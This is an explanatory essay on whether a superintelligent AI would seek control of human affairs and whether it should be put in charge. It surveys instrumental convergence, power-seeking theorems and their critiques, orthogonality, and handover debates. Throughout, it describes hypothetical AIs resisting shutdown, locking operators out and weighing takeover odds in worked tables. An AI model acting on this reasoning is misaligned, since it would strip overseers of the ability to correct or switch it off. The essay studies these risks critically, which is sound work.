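# Would a superintelligent AI seek control of human affairs, and should it be put in charge?

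## The two questions and the terms they need

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. Philosophers, AI researchers and, more recently, the heads of AI companies have argued about whether such an AI would try to take control of human affairs, and whether people should put it in charge of them. Answering the first question requires predicting how the AI would behave. The second is a question of ethics and politics, like whether generals or bishops should govern.

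Answering one question doesn't answer the other. An AI might want power it has no right to, or be offered power it doesn't want. One example that can illustrate all four combinations of answers is a town in a dry region whose water system consists of a reservoir, some pumps and a few hundred valves.

| | People have good reason to put it in charge | People have no good reason to put it in charge |
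|---|---|---|
| It does not seek control | After a long public trial, residents vote to give the final say on drought rationing to a system that never asked for it. | A system finds leaks better than any engineer, which is no reason to let it choose who goes without water. |
| It seeks control | A system asks for the job, publishes its plan, accepts the vote and goes when residents dismiss it. | A system locks the engineers out of the pumps because it can cut waste faster alone. |

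Films about AI mostly show the system that locks the engineers out. The system that asks to be put in charge may seem odd, but human elections depend on candidates who want power, and voters do not usually reject them for ambition alone. Someone who thinks no AI should ever govern will say that the middle column should be empty. That may be right, but it requires an argument about who may govern, and proof that an AI had no ambition would neither provide that argument nor refute it.

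The two questions are connected in one way. If a system has seized the pumps before, residents have evidence about how it would treat them, and they would be foolish to ignore that evidence when deciding whether to give the system more to run.

### What it would mean for an AI to want control

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out which means lead to which ends, without including wisdom or kindness. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. The man may well be irrational, but he could still plan his agonising Tuesdays brilliantly, which would make him highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

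The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that intelligence can simply keep rising past the human level. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can know only what observation and experiment have taught it. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that his argument needs no subtler sense than that. Pinker has a point about unevenness. In *AI #197* of his weekly newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz judged OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a gain in intelligence but a step back in many kinds of usefulness. But this section's definition of superintelligence does not need a single scale, because one can compare an AI with the best humans field by field. Pinker's point about observation still holds under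 this definition, since even a superintelligence would not know where the town's old pipes ran until it had some way to find out.

As of December 2026, people in the field do not agree that any system is a superintelligence, though AI leads in many fields. On 21 November, a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, claimed a proof, found with Claude's help, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians were still checking it two days later (Raj, *Superintelligence is arriving*, 2026), but by the 26th Mowshowitz was treating it as settled (*AI #196*, 2026). Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, credited the result to "super intelligence", while Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, wrote only that superintelligence was very close (ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026). Forecasts vary widely.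 The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline is now an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI, in 2027. Mowshowitz reports this in *AI #194* and tells readers to be ready as well for a 2029 that looks mostly normal.

A superintelligent AI could want control as a final goal, which an agent wants for its own sake, or as an instrumental goal, which it wants only as a means to something else. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filling out a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to do it, but people with very different lives do it because the trouble that follows from not doing it would get in the way of whatever else they care about. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful, including resources and continued operation. If that claim holds for control, an AI could try to run the waterworks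 without valuing water or control for its own sake, so its having no lust for power would be less reassuring than it sounds.

In what follows, a "goal" is whatever outcome an agent's behaviour reliably steers towards, leaving aside whether the agent feels anything. Some readers will object that a machine cannot want anything unless it is conscious. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence would kill everyone, dismiss this objection, writing that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win depends on how you define the word. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* replies that the question matters for prediction, and that much of their argument makes sense only if AI systems come to have intentions in the full sense. For chess, at least, leaving consciousness aside works well enough. A player who expects Stockfish to defend its king will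 predict its moves better than one who does not, and neither needs a view about its inner life. It is harder to say whether the same is true of a system acting in the open world, where nobody has written down what counts as winning.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI has the goals and dispositions its makers meant it to have. The definition includes dispositions because, according to Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, whether an agent seizes power depends only somewhat on its long-term goals and more on how strongly it is inclined to cooperate and to respect law, property and freedom. For example, two systems might both want a town to have clean water forever, but one waits for the council's permission to act while the other takes over the water supply. A perfectly aligned system can still be bad, because its makers may have intended something vile.

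### Advising, doing, deciding and having the right to decide

Suppose a town buys an AI system for its waterworks. In the first year the system advises. It forecasts demand for July and recommends a ban on watering lawns, and the manager can accept or reject the advice. In the second year it carries out a task. The manager has ordered that the reservoir stay above a certain level and that pressure at the hospital not fall, and the system opens and closes valves to follow those orders. Then a drought comes that the orders do not cover, and the system decides whether the farms, the laundry or the houses on the hill go short.

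Whether the system has the right to decide is a separate question, which studying the valves won't answer. We would have to look at the town and ask whether anyone with the authority to give the system that job did so, and whether the people on the hill ought to accept a decision that leaves them without water.

Power is the ability to bring about what one wants, with or without a right to it. Authority is a right to make decisions that bind others. The system already had considerable power in its second year, when it could have cut off the laundry at any moment but had no right to. Power without authority is also common in human institutions. *Types of handoff to AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and that boards and shareholders spend little time watching them. Authority can also exist without power. The council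 might appoint the system as rationing officer, but the crew who turn the valves by hand might ignore it.

Legitimacy is the property of a government or decision-maker that makes its use of power over people rightful. A signed appointment is not enough to confer it. If the councillors had taken bribes from the vendor to appoint the system, the residents could fairly say that it had no right to make decisions about their water. Good results may not be enough either. Suppose the system rations water better than the manager ever did, and some residents say that it has earned the job. They are appealing to the idea behind epistocracy, the philosophers' term for government by those who know best. Their neighbours may accept every figure about the water and still object that nobody asked them whether the system should have the job.

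The distinction between doing a task and making decisions is the hardest to apply in practice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on it in a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*. He says that AI that drives a car, designs a cancer drug or writes a whole program is not "running the world". He has mixed views about automating such tasks, but calls handing governance to AI a terrible idea. Anthropic sells AI that does tasks, so the distinction suits his commercial interests, though that doesn't make it wrong. But large tasks involve decisions, and Mowshowitz remarks that the AI writing software on his own computer already has some decision-making power. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* uses "deferring" for an arrangement in which AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, manage outside risks and make the strategic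 decisions. A company could gradually adopt this arrangement as a sensible division of labour without anyone asking whether the AIs had a right to decide.

The next terms concern what people might owe an AI. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Moral status is the property of mattering morally for one's own sake, and many people think sentience is enough to confer it. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and may be sentient. It could therefore have moral claims on the town, perhaps including a claim not to be made to suffer or deleted without good reason. But a claim to decent treatment is very different from a claim to govern. Infants have moral status but no say in decisions about the reservoir, and the water board can make decisions that bind the whole town even though the board itself is not sentient.

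### Succession and handover

People who expect or want AI to be in control hold very different views, but critics have tended to attack them all as "successionism". In October 2026 Alexander split that label into succession and handover. Succession is the view that AI should replace humans as the ruling or dominant kind of being, even if this harms human interests. Alexander calls it very bad. Handover (some authors write "handoff") means deliberately giving AI systems control of high-stakes public decisions for the benefit of people. Its supporters put human interests first and think aligned AIs in control might serve those interests well.

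Alexander finds handover plausible. He has also taken part in the wider argument about AI, co-writing *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway AI progress, and contributing to a plan for joint American and Chinese regulation (*Introducing Plan A*, 2026). He thinks of the state as a provider of services such as public order and coordination, so automating it is in principle no more insulting to the public than automating rubbish collection. His essay discusses five proposals, the mildest being an army of AI soldiers loyal to democracy. Critics often define the idea by its most extreme form. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines it as the belief that humanity should give some all-powerful AI ultimate control over the future of the species.

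Succession does have adherents, and the usual example is the British philosopher Nick Land. According to Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), a hostile second-hand summary, Land regards capitalism as uniquely suited to bringing about human extinction in favour of an artificial superintelligence. Alexander complained that critics were treating people like him as sympathisers of people like Land. When his commenters objected, he conceded that the essays he had linked to do distinguish between the two groups.

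The two sides still talk past each other, because both views end with AI in control and an objection to one often doesn't apply to the other. *A case against successionism for Galaxy-brain Gavin*, another LessWrong post, appeals to the Lindy effect, the rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a long time will probably last much longer. It argues that humanity has a far longer record of evolving and improving than any AI has, so even someone with no special loyalty to humans should bet on them to keep flourishing. A supporter of handover can accept this argument, since a handover is supposed to leave humanity alive and well.

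It happens in the other direction too. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) objects that even optimistic visions of rule by a benevolent AI leave little room for human self-determination. Replying that an aligned AI would treat people kindly answers someone who fears extinction, but not Teslo, who already grants that it would. A rough way to sort many of these exchanges is to ask whether the objection would still hold if AI ruled entirely for the good of people. Teslo's objection would, but the argument from the Lindy effect would not.

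Some critics have reason to give Alexander's distinction little weight. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, objects in *The Silent Consensus* to any end of human primacy, even one that might benefit people tremendously. His charge that the industry quietly expects such an end helped start a dispute among AI companies. Supporters of handover face a more awkward problem, because the distinction rests on purpose and purposes can fail. A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* describes a path on which AI researchers and AIs each pursue their own aims, nobody violates anyone's property rights, and AI replaces humans anyway.

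A handover could avoid that outcome if the AI really did serve people, which depends on alignment, or if people could take control back when it did not. The second safeguard disappears under lock-in, the fixing of values or institutions so firmly that later generations cannot change them. For example, a council that gives its AI the final say on rationing, but keeps the power to repeal the appointment, can reverse its decision if the AI serves the town badly. If the council has also permanently sealed the manual valves, repeal won't restore its control, and the town depends on the AI being aligned.

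## Would almost any goal lead an AI to seek control?

A town that has sealed its manual valves depends on its AI not seeking more power than the town gave it. Many researchers think this is a bad risk, even if the AI's final goal has nothing to do with ruling anyone. Their reason is instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would probably have certain "basic drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom developed the idea in 2012, and his version assumes only that the AI plans well enough to notice what would help it achieve its goal.

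### The means that serve most goals

Suppose an AI's only final goal is to calculate digits of pi. It will calculate more of them if it is still running next year, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, even if it places no value on its own existence. It will also calculate more if it still has the same goal next year, so it has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal. Better reasoning and technology would speed up the work, and enough energy and matter would let it build more computers. Survival, stable goals, intelligence, technology and resources are therefore all useful means to its goal. The list would be nearly the same if the goal were to make paperclips or to count the grains of sand on a beach.

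This AI would have two reasons to control people. Engineers could stop it from computing digits of pi by switching it off or changing its goal. People, their land and their power stations are also resources it could use. As Eliezer Yudkowsky put it, the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else. If it ran the power grid, the chip factories and the police, it could keep people from switching it off and would not have to ask them for electricity.

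Bostrom allows for exceptions. An agent might change its own final goals so that others could trust it to keep its bargains. An agent with reliable expert advice might have little use for more intelligence of its own. Agents with equally powerful rivals might find that expansion takes too many resources. So the pi calculator might buy its electricity for years. But Bostrom worries that it would stop cooperating as soon as it expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity.

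The argument has a gap, though, because an agent won't necessarily pursue everything that would be useful to it. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft posted for comment, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him with his aims, yet he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values his time more than the money and would probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds moral reasons. Money would help him too, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

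How far an agent would go to gain power also matters. Most people pursue some money and influence, but few rob banks for them and almost nobody tries to rule the world. Thorstad argues that to support a forecast of catastrophe, one has to show that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue some means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Showing that power is useful is not nearly enough. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds an earlier problem in the idea that a means "promotes" a goal. He considers two accounts of promotion, one based on probability and one on fit, and doubts that either supports the dangerous version of the thesis.

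### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their model is a Markov decision process, a standard tool in machine learning. The world has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent picks an action that determines the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

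For example, suppose an engineer is about to switch off the waterworks AI. If the AI lets her, it stays off for good. If it blocks the switch, it can keep the reservoir permanently full, half full or empty. We know nothing about what the AI wants, so we give each of these four outcomes an independent random score between 0 and 1. Each outcome is equally likely to get the top score, and three of the four require blocking the switch. An AI that always pursues its top-scoring outcome will therefore block the switch three times in four.

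Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can no longer affect it. The average is over all the reward functions we think the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the waterworks example, the off state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single random score. The state just after the AI blocks the switch has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random scores.

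Their results hold even when scores are not spread evenly between 0 and 1. Any reward function can be reshuffled by assigning its rewards to different states. Suppose the options that one action opens up include a copy of all those a second action opens up, with the same structure under different labels. Then, under some conditions on how the two sets of options connect, at least as many of the reshuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second. For example, an AI that gives "off" a score of 1 and every water level a score of 0 does best if the engineer switches it off. But the 1 could go to any of four states, and in three of those cases the AI blocks the switch.

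A related theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. Turner and colleagues conclude from it that such agents tend to avoid shutdown, since an agent that is off can't reach any other state. They use Pac-Man as an example. Most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score, make it best not to walk straight into a ghost, because a dead player is stuck on the "game over" screen.

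The same paper explains why its results are far from a forecast about real machines. The proofs cover optimal policies in finite worlds, but even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments. Turner and colleagues also constructed an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. Counting reshuffles treats them all as equally likely, while real designers try to specify a good reward. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but write that they do not yet formally understand when or why seeking POWER leads an agent to disempower anyone. The results are much more relevant to whether an AI would avoid being switched off than to whether it would try to take over a government.

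Thorstad challenges the method of counting outcomes. Suppose the engineer's switch sends the AI to a place he calls Dreamland, which it can never leave but where it can move freely among many harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. If there are nine of these states and three water levels, and all twelve are scored at random, the best score falls in Dreamland three times in four. The reasoning that had the AI resisting the off switch now implies that most AIs would accept it, and that designers could make an AI safer just by adding harmless states to Dreamland. A sensible AI would surely see these states as much the same and score them alike, but that means the number of outcomes on a branch was never a good guide to what an AI would choose. A full reservoir and an empty one do differ in ways that matter to many goals, so blocking the switch may still be the more common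 choice, but the reason would be what AIs are likely to want.

What AIs are likely to want depends on how people train them. Thorstad values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would give a man who prefers to rob her, but Thorstad could not easily have turned out that way. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of reassigning values among them would make him prefer a crime, yet he is no more dangerous than before. An AI that learned its values from reasonably good examples might be just as unlikely to have turned out badly. Whether training is that reliable is one of the main disputes about AI safety, and counting the possible goals that would lead an AI to seek control cannot settle it.

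### An agent whose desires nobody knows

Gallow grants that we can't predict what training will produce. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. Each complete way the world could go gets a score, every score has the same average, and learning one tells us nothing about the others. He then asks what Sia would do if she were rational. His published version, *Instrumental Divergence*, keeps the draft's conclusion that most of Bostrom's list fails this test.

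Goals that don't fit the list are easy to find. If Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, hoarding resources would just keep you waiting. More generally, Gallow proves that for any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. This is consistent with the waterworks example, because "off" beats each of "full", "half full" and "empty" half the time, but has to beat all three to be Sia's first choice.

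He does find that Sia would lean towards some kinds of choice. She would tend to favour acts that leave less to chance. An act that is certain to bring about one world gets that world's score, while an act that might bring about either of two worlds gets an average of their scores, and averages tend to fall nearer the middle. So the gamble is less often the best option, and also less often the worst. In his example with three acts, the chances of being chosen are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. Sia would also tend to keep her present desires, because a later self with different desires might pick something she now likes less. And she would lean towards choices that lead to further choices. If each day she can take that day's prize and end the game, or wait for the next one, she will probably wait on the first day, since the first prize is unlikely to be better than all the others.

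None of these leanings is a drive to take control. A takeover's outcome depends on how people respond, so a preference for leaving less to chance might count against trying one. A preference for further choices is also different from a preference for staying alive. Gallow imagines offering Sia a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, with the same offer repeated each time she survives. Other things being equal, a Sia who picks a plan at the start and sticks to it will probably play the first round, because more plans begin that way. And a choice that is more likely than another can still be very unlikely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

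Even the tendency to preserve goals is open to dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

One reader's objection to Gallow's draft exposes a real weakness in his method. The even odds apply to a choice between two complete plans, but the commenter argued that instrumental convergence concerns how plans begin. Nearly all of the best plans could start with "improve your technology", even if any single plan is evenly matched with any other. In the commenter's model, 1,000 numbers describe the world and the AI has a million steps. At each step it can change one number by 0.01, or it can spend its first step on an upgrade that makes every later change ten times as large. Most goals would seem to favour the upgrade. Gallow replied that two of the biases he describes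 work in opposite directions here, because more plans might begin with the upgrade but their results might be harder to predict. He had no idea which bias would be stronger. The commenter then removed both biases by making every result certain and keeping the number of available actions the same.

Who is right depends on whether each possible world's score is independent of the rest, an assumption that other commenters attacked. If the scores are independent, bigger nudges don't help, because they reach different worlds but not more of them. Real goals rarely work like that. Someone who likes a full reservoir will usually like a nearly full one almost as much. When similar worlds get similar scores, an agent that can push the world further in its preferred direction will usually do better, so the commenter's upgrade helps. The critics seem to have the stronger argument on this point. However,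 their model includes nobody who might object to the upgrade, so it supports the claim that an agent would want better tools much more than the claim that it would want to control people.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle view. In his model, an agent is more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position gives a range that is wider in every direction than another's, an agent with random goals is almost certain to choose it, and will take at least some small risk to get it. Extra money or computing power comes close to widening the range in every direction. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so predicting what the agent will choose may require knowing its goals.

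### Goals that can be met and goals that keep growing

An example with four outcomes illustrates Tarsney's proof of this. One option lets an agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three with a one-in-three chance each. The other lets it raise any single outcome to a one-in-two chance, leaving the rest at one in six each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster should rule out the disaster, because the other option leaves a one-in-six chance of it. An agent that cares about only one outcome should raise its chance to one in two, because the first option would give it only one in three. Tarsney calls the first agent easy to please and the second hard to please, and neither option is the more powerful one for both agents.

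The same kind of difference determines whether a takeover is worth attempting. Suppose the waterworks AI can either use the means the town permits or try to seize control, and that a failed attempt leaves it with nothing. The invented numbers below show how much the better choice depends on the AI's goal.

| What the AI wants | Value by permitted means | Value if takeover succeeds | Chance of success | Average value of trying |
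|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir above the safe level (1 if so, 0 if not) | 0.99 | 1 | 90% | 0.90 |
| The same | 0.99 | 1 | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| As many computers as possible | 10 | 10,000,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| More computers, with each tenfold increase worth one point | 1 | 7 | 0.1% | 0.007 |

With the reservoir goal, the AI already has a 99% chance of getting what it wants, so it has almost nothing to gain from a takeover and should not attempt one that works nine times in ten. The AI that wants as many computers as possible should attempt a takeover even if its chance of success is only slightly better than one in a million. A growing goal doesn't always justify such long odds, though. If each tenfold increase is worth only one more point, the AI needs better than a one-in-seven chance before the attempt makes sense.

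Bostrom argues that even an AI with a modest goal could keep seeking resources. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then gather more resources to keep checking the count. He adds the condition that the AI can get these resources without giving up anything that matters to it. A takeover that might fail is a serious risk, so most AIs with modest goals would stop checking long before they attempted one.

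The second row of the table is more worrying. A superintelligence might be so capable that its takeover attempts would succeed 999 times in 1,000, and then even an AI with the reservoir goal would do better by trying. Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. In his model, absolute or nearly absolute power would tempt most agents unless their prospects without it were already very good or the downsides of seeking it were very large. But the reservoir AI would gain only 0.009 by taking over, so it wouldn't try if it minded seizing power by even 0.01 on the same scale. A slight respect for other people's authority could therefore be enough to stop an AI with modest goals from seeking control.

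Slight respect for people would not stop the AI that wants endless computers. Even if it considered a takeover as bad as losing a thousand computers, or a million, the attempt would still be worth making at the odds in the table. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping", in which an agent values a goal so much that the amount it could achieve outweighs the harm of disempowering people. He sees little reason to expect it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has imagined an AI, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, that gives everyone tumours to speed up its trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, by then an old model, and it refused, saying its goal would be to save lives. A refusal in a chat shows that the model understood the moral problem, but it is weak evidence of what a far more capable agent would do with the means to act. The behaviour of agents that have tools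 and a task is better evidence.

### From some power to control over everyone

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they are sympathetic to the objection that AIs might want power but not strongly enough to seek human extinction. They give the example of nation-states. A state that seeks power will not necessarily wipe out its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them. They also leave open exactly how strong convergence arguments are, and cite Gallow's work.

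The comparison with states is less comforting than it looks, because states hold back partly out of fear of retaliation, not only out of concern for foreigners. An AI with no serious rivals would have only concern for others to restrain it. Tarsney makes a similar distinction, arguing that the usefulness of power for most goals may be a poor guide to what future AIs will do if they live in a world like ours, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power and seeking it is dangerous. He thinks it is a much better guide if an AI has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

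An AI can gain power without people losing any. Tarsney describes friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses by it. If they wanted different things and stopped deferring, one friend's power would limit another's. The off switch is the clearest example of such a conflict between an AI and people, because either the engineer can use it or the AI can stop her.

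This makes it harder for people to keep control than to survive. Suppose an AI wanted resources on the scale Bostrom imagines, with probes spreading to other stars and galaxies. Leaving people the Earth would mean giving up a tiny fraction of what it could reach, so even slight concern for human beings might be enough for it to keep them alive. But letting them keep the ability to switch it off would put the whole project at risk, so an AI with that slight concern might spare people and still refuse to let them govern it.

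## Would it care about everyday human affairs?

An AI that refused to let people govern might still take no interest in how a town runs its schools. Whether it would care depends partly on what "care" means. The word covers at least three attitudes, and an AI could have any one without the others.

A superintelligent AI could value people for their own sake, so that a resident's broken leg counts as bad even if it affects nothing else the AI wants. A mother can love her grown-up son this way without wanting to run his household. The AI could also follow people's affairs closely only because people can help or hinder it. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of bees, which people could wipe out but protect because they pollinate plants. Or the AI could want to manage people's daily business, which might not serve them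 well. A system that schedules buses might keep them on time by having them skip stops where people are waiting.

An AI that valued people deeply might be the most eager to manage their affairs. People who ask whether an AI would care about us usually hope it would value us, but residents who want to run their own town also have to worry that it would run the town for them.

### Does intelligence bring moral concern?

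Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. On this view, a superintelligence would not necessarily be kind, although many people expect kindness to come with wisdom. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

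Bostrom draws some support from the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. On this view, an AI could know exactly how much a drought would hurt the town and do nothing about it. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right, because even if moral beliefs can move an agent by themselves, an AI might have some other desire strong enough to outweigh them. It might also be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral facts.

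The orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* distinguishes the claim that most combinations of intelligence and motivation are possible from the much stronger claim that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motivation. Knowing that a combination is possible tells us very little about how likely it is, just as the existence of a few novels without the letter "e" tells us very little about the next novel to be published.

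The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, which covers everything people can think about. The orthogonality thesis requires only instrumental intelligence, which Bostrom describes as skill at matching means to ends. People can think about ethics and about which goals are worth having, so a generally intelligent AI could too.

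Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a superintelligence that wants to win at Go. Those who fear it assume it would realise that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why its thinking would stop before it considered whether its goal was a good one. However, they accept that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could cause great damage if people designed or used it badly.

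The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the Go player could think about ethics and might sometimes question its final goal. But it would have to judge any new goal by its present one, so like the pi calculator it would almost always keep the goal it had. Häggström imagines an exception in which a more powerful AI wants a paperclip maker to preserve ecosystems instead. The more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip in sight unless it switches goals, and offers 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker would then sincerely adopt the new goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

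Häggström also explains why the Go-playing AI might never conclude that killing everyone is bad. More intelligent minds are less likely to hold false beliefs, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" only means "leads to fewer wins at Go", and killing everyone wouldn't change the number of wins, then the belief that killing everyone is bad is also false. This argument assumes that "bad" has no objective meaning that would bind the AI whatever its goal.

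Häggström therefore sets out three conditions that would together defeat his argument: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels it to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and he doubts it but doesn't rule it out. Even if it held, people might not be safe. If the true morality were to maximise pleasure, the AI might turn all available matter into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which would not be human brains.

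Häggström's reply is strongest for an agent with one clear goal. He suggests that people change their goals partly because they are confused about what they want, but an AI could be confused too. If training left it with dozens of conflicting aims, it would have to decide which to act on, and the moral arguments it knew might influence that choice. It could become kinder, or it could adopt a tidy theory that gave the town no weight. Greater intelligence could therefore change such an AI's goals without reliably improving them.

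In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against another hope, that an AI would need something like human feelings to think well. Someone who hears squawking in her bathroom looks because she is curious. An AI could instead estimate what it might learn by looking and weigh that against the time and effort required, and it would make the same discoveries as a curious person without enjoying them. For example, it could investigate strange noises every time, but discoloured patches of soil only when doing so took little effort.

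The promise of enjoyment would not persuade it to become curious either. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes. It could correctly predict that it would love being curious and never want to change back, but it would decline the change because it would also predict fewer cubes. They compare this to offering you a pill that would make you care about titanium cubes above all else. Your later self would be glad you took it, but that gives you no reason to take it now.

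Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is true of friendship, honour and most other parts of human psychology. Empathy seems to fit. People often predict what others will do by imagining how they feel, but a con man can understand a lonely widow well and still rob her. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that designers who knew how could give an AI human-like values, but they think the chance of getting the right kind of AI by luck is extremely small, because too few of the ways to do well in training lead to a safe mind. The example of curiosity can't establish that, because it shows that there is more than one way to do what curiosity does, but not how often training would produce each.

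### Would an indifferent AI leave us alone?

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI completely indifferent to people would be fatal to them. For example, an AI that took a town's reservoir to cool its computers could leave the residents thirsty without disliking them. Some find the idea of an indifferent AI reassuring, because people are indifferent to most beetles and most beetles live undisturbed.

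Plants and animals contain energy that an AI could use, and the Sun contains far more. If the AI enclosed the Sun to collect its light, the Earth would freeze, even if the AI did nothing to people directly. Soares argues that even with so much energy in space, the AI would have reason to take the Earth's too, so long as it got more energy out of the Earth than it spent collecting it.

People who have built one superintelligence might also build a rival to it. Soares thinks an AI would find it easier to kill them than to protect everything it owned from whatever they made next. This seems less convincing for a very powerful AI, which could probably watch people closely enough to stop them. A weaker AI, less sure of its hold on power, would have more reason to kill them. People might therefore be safer under the stronger AI, though they would live under permanent surveillance.

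People could also die as a side effect of AIs' industrial expansion, as beetles do when someone builds a car park. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt describes AIs expanding their industry so fast that they boil the oceans. He thinks that if AIs held all the power and had no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of this expansion.

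People have far more power than cows and horses but have not wiped out either. Soares points out that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that the remaining horses survive because some people like having them around. People keep cows because they can't yet make anything more useful out of the same material. To keep us around for similar reasons, an AI would need to like us or have a lasting use for us that nothing else could serve better.

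### What it would cost to spare the Earth

How much an AI would have to like us depends on what it would cost to keep us alive. The Sun sends its light out in all directions, and the Earth blocks only a small disc of it. The share it receives is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit:

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

R is the Earth's radius, about 6.4 million metres, and d is its distance from the Sun, about 150 billion metres. The Earth therefore receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and still collect almost all of the Sun's energy.

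Some enthusiasts for rapid AI progress conclude that we would be safe because a superintelligence would hardly miss the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's output. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky answers with the example of Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion. The same share of his fortune is about $77, but Arnault won't send you $77 just because he would hardly miss it. He would send it only if that achieved something he wanted.

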